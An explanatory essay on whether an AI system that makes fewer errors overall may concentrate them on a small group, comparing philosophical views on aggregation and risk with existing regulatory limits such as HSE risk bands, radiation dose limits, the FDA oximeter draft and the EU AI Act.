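Narrowing a gap between groups can raise the total number of errors, so a developer may have to choose between a system that makes fewer errors and one that spreads them more evenly. Suppose a bank with a million customers is choosing between two systems that sometimes freeze accounts by mistake. System A makes 100 of these serious errors a year, spread evenly across customers. System B makes 80, but 60 of them fall on a group of 10,000 people.

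| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors a year | 100 | 80 |
| Errors in the group of 10,000 | 1 | 60 |
| Errors among the other 990,000 | 99 | 20 |
| Annual risk for a member of the group | 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Annual risk for anyone else | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |

Choosing B over A prevents 79 errors outside the group and causes 59 inside it. Each outsider's risk falls by about 0.8 in 10,000, while each member's rises by 59 in 10,000, about 74 times as much.

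Philosophers disagree about whether small benefits to many people can together outweigh a large harm to one. They also disagree about whether to judge a choice *ex ante*, by the risks people face beforehand, or *ex post*, by what happens to them. The table shows what five views imply, assuming everyone is otherwise equally well off and every error does the same harm.

| View | Rule | Ex ante | Ex post |
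|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Minimise the sum of all harm | B | B |
| Priority to the worse-off | Harm counts for more if the victim is worse off | B | B |
| Maximin | Make the worst-off person as well off as possible | A | Tie |
| Limited aggregation | Add up harms, but ignore those much smaller than the largest competing harm | A or B | B |
| Contractualism | Choose what is most acceptable to the person with the strongest objection | A | B |

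If only outcomes matter, A is not the better choice. So A can be better only if people's risks matter in themselves, or if the two assumptions are wrong.

### Least total harm

The argument for B is that it leaves 20 fewer people with a frozen account, and an error is equally bad for its victim whichever group she belongs to. Someone who didn't know which of the million customers she was going to be would also prefer B, because it lowers her risk from 10 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000. Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend choosing the option with the best average outcome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, object that this reasoning treats a gain to one person as if it could make up for a loss to another.

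In *Risk Equity*, Viscusi defends a similar position on public safety. He argues that governments should equalise the cost of saving a life across policies, even if people's risks stay unequal. If one programme saves a life for $1 million and another for $10 million, moving $10 million from the second to the first saves nine more lives. Viscusi adds that this would help minorities, whom inefficient, politically driven policies currently disadvantage.

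But the total doesn't depend on how concentrated the harm is. B would look just as good if all 80 errors fell on 80 people who were certain to suffer them. Adding up harm also lets enough trivial losses outweigh a grave one. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end.

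Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones immediately, no matter how many people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people would agree. Even if Scanlon is right, the example does not count against B, because the errors B prevents are as serious as those it causes. The example would count against a system that caused a few wrongful arrests to save millions of people a few seconds each.

### Priority to the worse-off

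Under *prioritarianism*, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. Suppose an error in the group counts w times as much as an error outside it. The weighted total is then 99 + w for A and 20 + 60w for B, so A is better if

w > 79/59, or about 1.34

If everyone starts out equally well off and the weights apply to outcomes, this view gives no reason to weight errors in the group more heavily, because B's 80 victims end up no worse off than A's 100. Applying the weights to people's prospects instead makes little difference. Even if an error took away all of its victim's well-being, a risk of 6 in 1,000 would lower a group member's expected well-being by only 0.6%. If weights were inversely proportional to well-being, the group's weight would rise by about 0.6%, far less than the 34% needed.

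With the same weights, A becomes better if the group's members are already less than about three-quarters as well off as everyone else. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) proposes that judging whether people share a risk fairly should also involve considering past inequity. A group that has borne more than its share of earlier errors could then have a stronger claim, even if its members are not poorer today.

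Since the extra weight is limited, enough small gains to well-off people can still outweigh a terrible loss to someone worse off. *Maximin* avoids this by giving the worst-off person absolute priority. Its appeal is that nobody has to accept a worse position so that better-off people can gain more.

Maximin can lead to many more errors in total. Applied to risk, it would rank A above B even if A made 5,900 errors a year instead of 100, because everyone's risk under A would still be slightly lower than the group's risk under B. A developer could instead cap individual risk, as some safety regulators do, and choose the system with the fewest errors among those that meet the cap.

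### Limited aggregation

Many people want the number of people affected to count in some cases but not in others. Mann (2026) observes that it seems right to add up a million people's claims to treatment for broken fingers against one person's claim to treatment for a broken arm, but wrong to add up a million mild headaches against one person's life.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits both judgements. His later paper *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) sets it out roughly as follows:

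1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim. It is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. The decision-maker should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

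Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is relevant by imagining that its holder cares about herself as much as morality permits. She may use her own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic rather than to save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Headaches never count against a life, because she may not let a stranger die to spare herself a headache.

In an online survey of 532 people, 64% gave this pair of answers, 31% would save the one life in both cases, and 4% thought that enough headaches and enough cases of paraplegia could each outweigh that life. Most of the people invited were philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, so the result shows that the view appeals to people who think about such questions, but not how common it is among the public.

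Voorhoeve applies the principle only to choices whose outcomes are certain. All the errors in A and B are equally serious, so if claims depend on outcomes, every claim is relevant and B is better. If claims depend on risk, the answer depends on whether an outsider's gain of 0.8 in 10,000 is relevant to a member's loss of 59 in 10,000. If it is, the outsiders' gains add up to 79 errors avoided, against 59 added for members, and B is better. If it is not, A is better however many outsiders there are.

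Judging relevance by each person's risk can, oddly, make errors irrelevant just because they are spread over more people. Suppose the 79 errors that B prevents would all have fallen on another group of 10,000 people. B would lower each person's risk by 79 in 10,000, which is clearly relevant, so B would be the better choice. The same 79 errors spread over 990,000 people could be irrelevant, although B would spare just as many people.

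The principle can also reverse its verdict when equal claims are added to both sides. In this invented example, a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest one competing with it:

| | Side 1 | Side 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | One claim of 20 | Ten claims of 5 | Side 2, by 50 to 20 |
| After adding a claim of 100 to each side | 100 + 20 | 100, because claims of 5 no longer count | Side 1, by 120 to 100 |

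Patrick Tomlin argues that views like Voorhoeve's break plausible consistency rules. Mann discusses this argument in *The relevance view*, which defends limited aggregation. Joe Horton presents a related problem as a "fatal dilemma". On some versions of the view, two groups that each lose a separate comparison can win when they are combined and compared with the two winning groups combined. Hart rejects Horton's conclusion in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. The practical difficulty for a developer is that adding an unrelated serious error to both sides of a comparison could change which system looks better.

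### Contractualism and the strongest objection

Under Scanlon's *contractualism*, an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, as Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. People may object only on their own behalf, so the view does not add up harm across people, and a million viewers cannot combine their complaints against Jones. A person also cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

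Applying this view requires a way to measure the strength of objections when nobody knows who will be harmed. If strength depends on risk, A is easier to justify, because a member of the group can object that B adds 59 in 10,000 to her risk, while an outsider can object only that A adds 0.8 in 10,000 to his. If strength depends on the harm people actually suffer, someone will have an equally strong objection to each system. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that Scanlon allows such ties to be broken by the number of people with equally strong objections, which favours B.

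The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante version with an example that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If life with a paralysed leg has a value of 8 out of 10, the second vaccine has a higher expected value for each child, at 9.99. Frick therefore chooses it, although about 1,000 children will probably die.

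A third vaccine protects 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are known. Frick rejects it even if the only alternative is the vaccine that paralyses a leg, because nobody can tell the 1,000 that it was in their interest. Ex post contractualism would treat the second and third vaccines alike and choose the one that paralyses a leg over both.

Rüger criticizes relying on ex ante objections because they can depend on what the decision-maker happens not to know. He imagines that doctors have identified the 1,000 children but then lose the records. The third vaccine now appears worth the risk for every child, so Frick's view permits it, even though the same children will die.

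The objection applies to AI systems. Suppose B's developer has not found out which group suffers most of the errors. As far as anyone knows, each customer's risk is 8 in 100,000 under B and 10 in 100,000 under A, so B looks better for everybody. A disaggregated evaluation would then make an acceptable system unacceptable without changing what happens to any customer, which would give the developer a reason not to run one. Frick limits this problem by allowing ignorance as a justification only if finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably be expected to spend, so a developer who could afford the evaluation could not use ignorance as an excuse.

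*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections by objective risk instead of by what people know. The group's members would then have the same objection to B whether or not anyone had measured their risk. But a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input may already be certain to get a particular customer's case right or wrong, so it is unclear how much objective risk remains.

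Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve offer a more general principle. If a decision-maker knows that she would choose the same option whatever the missing information turned out to be, she should choose it now. In their example, two boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind without treatment. One medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The other gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get full sight.

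The gamble has a higher expected value for each boy, 0.825. But someone who gives enough weight to the worse-off would prefer the first medicine if she knew which boy would lose, whether Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore not choose the gamble just because she doesn't know which boy will lose.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve see a similar conflict in a 2009 decision by a US task force, which advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Routine screening would have helped some of the women who ended up worst off, those with undetected cancer. They think public officials should give extra weight to outcomes for the worst off, though a doctor advising one patient may have good reason to follow that patient's expected interest.

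This principle doesn't always favour A, even though many people would reject B if they knew which group it harmed. Full information would also include the names of everyone harmed, 100 under A and 80 under B. Someone who would choose the shorter list no matter whose names were on it should choose B.

One way to resist this conclusion is to argue, as some philosophers do, that an unequal outcome is less unfair if everyone had the same chance of ending up on either side. On this view, A's victims were at least treated equally beforehand. Others think equal chances matter only because they prevent favouritism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not choose between these views. A developer who holds the first view could prefer A, but would have to accept 20 more victims a year for the sake of equal chances.

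### When contractualism forbids too much

Both versions of contractualism have trouble with large numbers. In another of Frick's examples, rescuing a trapped miner would use up money that could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would be expected to save two lives, but no other miner has as strong a claim as the trapped one, so Frick would rescue him. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would be expected to save 20 lives. Frick concedes that the theory then goes too far and that concern for overall well-being must override it at some point.

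The same problem arises with A and B. If objections depend on how much each choice adds to a person's risk, ex ante contractualism favours A until A makes about 3,000 errors a year. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) examines similar conflicts in public health between saving more people and saving those most at risk. He concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but cannot be a complete ethics of risk.

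Ex post contractualism can forbid ordinary activities. Endörfer discusses people who live under a flight path but never fly. If ten million of them each face a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris, about ten will be injured. Each of those ten has a stronger objection than any passenger who would have to give up flying, so the theory appears to prohibit air travel.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that really avoid adding up harm across people would rule out all action, since almost everything people do puts others at some risk. A bank that checks a million accounts for fraud will wrongly freeze some whichever software it uses, and checking none would let more fraud through. Any workable error tolerance for such a system has to give some weight to how many people its errors harm.

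### Equal risks and catastrophes

People who want everyone to face the same risk may also want to avoid disasters that harm many people at once. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that these aims conflict when risks are independent. The reasoning is easiest to follow with two people, whose risks of harm are p and q. Suppose that p + q, the expected number of people harmed, is fixed at s. Then

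- the chance that both are harmed is pq
- the chance that neither is harmed is (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − s + pq
- the chance that exactly one is harmed is s − 2pq

Since pq = (s² − (p − q)²)/4, it grows as the two risks become more equal. Equalising them therefore makes both extreme outcomes more likely:

| | Risks of 30% and 10% | Risks of 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither harmed | 63% | 64% |
| Exactly one harmed | 34% | 32% |
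| Both harmed | 3% | 4% |

Let u(k) be the value of an outcome in which k people are harmed. The expected value is

(1 − s)u(0) + s × u(1) + pq × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

Someone who prefers equal risks wants pq to be as large as possible, so the part in square brackets must be positive for her. She therefore prefers an even chance of no victims or two victims to the certainty of one. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference.

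The two aims are incompatible only if the value of an outcome depends solely on the number of people harmed. A person who also values equal chances for their own sake can consistently hold both aims, though she may still have to trade one against the other. It is unclear which aim most people put first. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reported that most people surveyed cared more about avoiding catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich's later review of many studies, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found more evidence against this attitude than for it.

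The conflict hardly matters when errors are rare and independent and the population is large. If B's 80 errors were spread evenly over all one million customers, the standard deviation of the annual total (how much it varies from year to year) would rise only from about 8.92 to 8.94.

Errors that happen together are a much greater concern. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove that increasing the correlation between two people's risks, without changing either person's risk, always makes the distribution of harm more catastrophic. They give the example of a new navigation system that makes drivers' accident risks more equal but contains a bug that could crash every car's system on the same day.

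System A could also average 100 errors a year by making none for nine years and then 1,000 in the tenth, after a faulty update. Each customer's average annual risk would still be 1 in 10,000, but staff who can normally correct 100 errors might take months to correct 1,000. Equalising risks can make disasters less likely if it makes errors coincide less often. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, one person has a 50% risk of dying and another has an independent 25% risk, so both die 12.5% of the time. Giving each a 37.5% risk instead could equalise their risks in a way that ensures they never both die.

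### Disadvantage, repetition, consent and repair

Even someone who cares only about total harm has reason to prefer A if an error in the group does, on average, more than 1.34 times as much harm as one outside it, because A then causes less harm than B despite making more errors. A frozen account could easily do that much more damage to people with no savings, who may miss a rent payment, than to people with a second account.

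Repeated errors on the same people can have the same effect, because later ones are often harder to correct. Repetition also increases the gap in risk. If errors are independent from year to year, a member of the group has about a 5.8% chance of at least one error over ten years under B, compared with 0.1% under A. If the same 60 people are affected every year, their risk is 100%, and they have a far stronger objection than someone facing the group's average risk would.

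Consent can weaken an objection if people understand the risk and can refuse without losing much. A customer who chooses an experimental feature has less reason to complain about its errors than a welfare applicant in Amsterdam, who had no practical way to avoid the city's fraud checks. Agreeing to a bank's terms of service is weak consent if every other bank uses similar software.

The justification also depends on who benefits. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* notes that a small group often bears the risk of large projects such as power plants while a different group benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. This allows an individual decision to disadvantage someone if other decisions make up for it.

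Suppose manual checks had wrongly frozen the accounts of 2% of the group each year. B would then reduce the group's risk to 0.6%, but this might not satisfy Hansson's condition. The group could point out that A would reduce its risk much further and that nearly all the advantage of choosing B goes to others. The bank would have a better answer if the group benefited more than others from B's fraud prevention. Hansson's condition is hard to apply because a company can make almost any decision look fair by counting enough unrelated benefits as part of the system.

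If an error is reversible, the bank can also compensate the victims. Suppose each wrongful freeze costs its victim $10,000 and money can fully repair the damage. Compensating everyone would cost the bank $800,000 a year under B and $1 million under A, so B would be cheaper and nobody would end up worse off. Compensation cannot repair a death, and it is doubtful that it can fully repair the harm of a wrongful arrest.

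The compensation must go to the people who are actually harmed. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why, because it measures people's objections by their risk before anyone is harmed. On that view, it would seem enough under B to pay each member of the group $60 a year for a 0.6% risk of losing $10,000. This costs the same $600,000 as compensating the group's 60 victims in full, but leaves each victim with $9,940 of uncompensated loss.

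### How much evidence is enough?

These arguments take the numbers of errors as known, but a developer has only estimates. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that deciding how much evidence is enough is a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the remaining chance of error is tolerable, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that showing a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require much stronger evidence than showing a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

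The rule for setting thresholds by relative harm also applies to accepting a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that B puts no group at a risk above 6 in 1,000. If wrongly accepting it would do four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the developer should accept it only if it is at least 80% likely to be true. If wrongly accepting it would do 19 times as much harm, the developer should require at least 95%. A developer that always requires the same level of certainty therefore treats the relative harm of the two mistakes as the same in every case.

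The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting any, and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on limited evidence. Jeffrey's advice is still useful to a developer, because a manager who sees only "passed" or "failed" cannot tell how much uncertainty the engineers thought acceptable.

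But engineers who report probabilities still make some value judgements. They may have to decide which complaints count as serious errors, or how long to keep looking for groups with high error rates. If they stop early, they save money but increase the chance that the bank adopts B without knowing about the 10,000 people who would bear most of its errors.

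## What limits do safety regulators and the law already set?

Regulators of factories, nuclear power and air pollution have long had to decide how much risk a few people may bear. Several cap the risk to the most exposed person and also make operators reduce the total harm. Laws that apply to AI seldom set a numerical limit, so the organisation that builds or uses a system usually has to choose its own.

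### Britain's tolerability bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first developed its approach for nuclear power. HSE published a document on the subject in February 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in his report on a planned power station. The 1992 edition divided risks into three regions, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries. It uses these figures for a person's annual risk of death:

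| Region | Workers | Public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the existing controls working |

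HSE treats the figures as guidelines, and most risk reduction happens in the middle band. Since a court case in 1949, an employer there may skip a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a measure costs £3 million and should prevent £2 million of harm, the employer would have to pay for it even though it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate.

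The upper limit protects each person however many others would gain from exposing them to the risk, which answers the kind of individual complaint that contractualists care about. Below the limit, the decision depends on total harm and cost. HSE also has a separate limit for disasters, and considers it intolerable for the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people to exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* gives the public reaction to a major disaster as an example of how a risk can offend "society's collective sense of equity and fairness".

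### Why radiation workers have individual limits

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, sets out three principles. Any use of radiation must do more good than harm (justification). Operators must keep the number of people exposed and their doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors (optimisation). No individual may receive more than a fixed dose from all regulated sources combined.

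The International Commission on Radiological Protection's 2007 recommendations set the radiation dose limit for the public at 1 millisievert a year, less than half of what people receive on average from natural sources. Workers may receive up to 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year.

The individual limit is needed because the people who benefit from radiation are often not the people exposed to it, and a low total dose can still leave a few people with far too much. In an invented example, five expert welders could repair a reactor with a dose of 60 millisieverts each, or 300 in total. Forty less skilled welders would take longer and receive 10 each, or 400 in total. The limit of 50 per person rules out the first plan, even though the second would cause a third more cancers on average under the regulators' assumption that cancer risk is proportional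 to dose.

The limits do not apply to patients having scans or radiotherapy, because the person exposed is also the one who benefits.

### The benzene rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same choice between individual and total risk when it regulated benzene, an industrial chemical that causes cancer. A 1987 court decision required it first to find an acceptable level of risk without considering costs, and then to set a standard with "an ample margin of safety", when it could consider them. In 1988 the agency proposed several ways to judge whether a risk was acceptable. One limited the total number of cancer cases to one a year. Two others limited the most exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer, to either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

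Under EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the most exposed person's lifetime risk should ordinarily be no higher than about 1 in 10,000. Other evidence can override this limit, partly because estimates for different chemicals are not equally reliable. The agency then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. It also weighs the total number of cases, because even a low risk to each person can cause a lot of illness if enough people are exposed. EPA rejected using any of these measures alone because each left out important information about health.

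For one group of chemical plants, EPA estimated that the most exposed person had a cancer risk of 2 in 100,000 and that emissions would cause one cancer every 300 years. More controls would have cut emissions by less than 1% and cost about $200,000 a year, so EPA required none. If cancers fall in proportion to emissions, those controls would have cost more than $6 billion for each cancer prevented. For benzene storage tanks, where the highest risk could have been as high as 4 in 10,000, EPA ordered controls that reduced it to 3 in 100,000.

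EPA's limit of 1 in 10,000 is far stricter than HSE's limit for the public, even though the number is the same. HSE's figure is a risk of death per year, while EPA's is a risk of cancer over 70 years, or about 1.4 in a million per year.

Congress later made polluters install the best controls that similar plants had achieved. EPA must then assess the remaining risk and set further standards if they are needed for an ample margin of safety. European AI law uses a similar idea of "residual risk".

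### A limit on differences between skin tones

A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and uses light to estimate blood oxygen. Some oximeters read too high for people with dark skin, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes a numerical limit on how much the error can differ by skin tone, a kind of limit that is rare in any field.

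Manufacturers would test the device on at least 150 healthy adults, sorted into three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter in each. They would lower the participants' oxygen levels under controlled conditions and compare the device's readings with blood samples. The device should then meet these criteria, with statistical confidence:

| What is compared | Limit |
|---|---|
| Typical error over all readings (the square root of the average squared error) | Below 3 percentage points |
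| Largest difference in average error between skin-tone groups, when true oxygen saturation is 70–85% | Below 3.5 points |
| The same difference, when true saturation is above 85% | Below 1.5 points |

A further test applies the same limits on differences to a continuous measure of skin colour at the place where the sensor sits.

The first limit alone would give little protection to a group. If people with the darkest skin provided 30% of the readings and the device were perfect for everyone else, their typical error could be almost 5.5 points (3/√0.3). The other limits prevent the device from reading much higher for one group than for another, but they compare average errors, in which errors that are too high and too low cancel out. Suppose, with the same 30% share, a device is always 1 point off for people with lighter skin and always 5 points off for those with the darkest, too high half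 the time and too low the other half. It would pass the limits on differences because its average error for the darkest group is zero, and it would pass the first limit because its typical error over all readings is about 2.9 points. A separate limit on each group's typical error would catch this.

As of April 2026, FDA still labelled the proposal a draft, "Not for implementation", and even a final version would be non-binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also listed a pulse oximeter document. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which the agency will complete if it has the resources.

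Past experience suggests that voluntary guidance changes little. In 2013, the FDA recommended testing devices on people with diverse skin tones. According to Sleep Review, a team led from Johns Hopkins searched the public summaries of devices the FDA had cleared and found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

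Stricter testing also has drawbacks. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who welcomed the new draft as a great step forward but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless the agency refined it.

### Self-driving cars and people outside them

Self-driving cars raise the question of whether fewer injuries overall can justify more injuries for one kind of road user. In this invented example, injuries fall by 30%, but those to people on foot or on bicycles rise by half:

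| Injuries a year | Human drivers | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 800 | 400 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |

Under Germany's 2017 ethics guidelines, regulators should license automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human drivers. They also say that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission went further and recommended that no category of road user should end up at greater risk than before, a standard the cars in the example would not meet.

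Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make roads safer overall. It sets no numerical limit for pedestrians.

The best evidence so far does not show that driverless cars shift risk to pedestrians. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, compared its cars' first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A smaller group, such as children, could still fare worse than these averages. In 2023 researchers tested eight pedestrian-detection programs and found that they detected adults about 20 percentage points more often than children. But these were research programs that relied on camera images, and a commercial car also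 has other sensors.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under Article 9, a provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

The article does not define "acceptable", so the provider must choose a level. But it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a tolerance to fit the results. Judging each hazard separately also helps when errors cluster in one situation. For example, a provider of medical triage software could not offset a high risk of missing asthma attacks with good results on strokes. The article has no equivalent rule for groups of people, though providers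 must consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

Other articles are similarly open-ended:

- *Data.* Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights (*Article 10*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).
- *Accuracy.* A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider states in the instructions (*Article 15*, from the European Commission).
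- *Group performance.* The instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate" (*Article 13*, also from the European Commission).

A hospital may learn a product's overall accuracy but not how well it works for older patients, if the provider decides that a breakdown by patient group isn't appropriate.

Privacy law often makes it difficult to break down error rates by group, because data on ethnicity, health and sexual orientation have special protection. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, was added in 2026 and lets developers and users of AI systems process these data if that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. A developer who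 wants to check the next version on the same people may therefore have to collect the data again. The article explicitly does not require anyone other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cooley, a law firm, explains that an amending law moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Cooley also lists an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that deadline covered systems already on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Those standards could eventually contain more specific requirements than the Act does.

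### The Bridges judgment

The Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, used this duty to challenge South Wales Police, which had scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on several grounds. On equality, it found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. The judges understood the commercial reasons for this, but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to a supplier. They also held that having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it was not enough to meet that duty.

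The court did not find that the software was biased, and it set no maximum error rate or gap between groups. The equality duty governs how an authority reaches its decision. A police force that measures a large gap, considers it seriously and still uses the software may have met this duty, although the people affected could bring a separate discrimination claim.

Bridges also argued that the court should consider the effect on everyone whose face was scanned, not only on him. The judges rejected this argument and, like Scanlon, declined to add up small burdens. They said that a negligible effect on one person does not carry more weight because many others experience it too.

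### The four-fifths rule and its decline

Under employment guidelines adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treated a hiring test as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's. If an employer's test selects 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The employer can still defend the test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

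The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates, not their error rates, so a perfectly accurate test can fail it if a larger share of one group's applicants is qualified. The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates. If software passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is about 0.92, which is above four-fifths, but women are rejected five times as often as men.

The 1978 guidelines are part of a wider doctrine, *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be illegal discrimination even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement the lowest priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In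 May 2025 a federal judge let an age discrimination case over Workday's hiring software proceed as a nationwide collective action.

States and cities have taken different approaches to automated decisions:

- *Colorado.* The AI law passed in 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, without giving a maximum gap. In August 2025 legislators who could not agree on a replacement postponed it from February to June 2026.
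- *Illinois.* Since January 2026 employers may not use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever they intended.
- *Texas.* A law that took effect the same month bans only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.
- *New York City.* Employers that use automated hiring tools must publish a yearly audit comparing selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, and auditors may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data.

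The New York audit would catch a tool that treats Black men and white women badly while treating each race and each sex equally on average. But the 2% exception can leave the smallest groups out of the audit. State AI laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order.

### Which rules contain a number?

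| Rule | Number | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's tolerability bands | 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | A person's risk of death |
| Radiation limits | 20 millisieverts a year for workers, 1 for the public | A person's dose |
| EPA's benzene rule | About 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime, as a presumption | The most exposed person's risk of cancer |
| FDA's draft on oximeters | 3.5 or 1.5 points, non-binding | Difference in average error between skin tones |
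| US four-fifths rule | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Ratio of selection rates |
| EU AI Act | None | The provider decides what risk is acceptable |
| British equality duty | None | The public authority must investigate and consider bias |
| Colorado, Illinois and New York City | None | Care, effects or published audits |

None of these rules limits how often an AI system may be wrong about the people it serves worst.

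### Can a dose limit work for a model's errors?

A radiation worker wears a badge that records the dose, so the employer can compare each person's total with the limit. There is no similar record of the wrong decisions software makes about a person, and no AI regulator tracks the total. If a bank, a landlord and an employer all use software that fails on the same unusual name, each may be within its own tolerance while one person bears all three errors. Radiation protection handles multiple sources by allowing each one only part of the total dose a person may receive.

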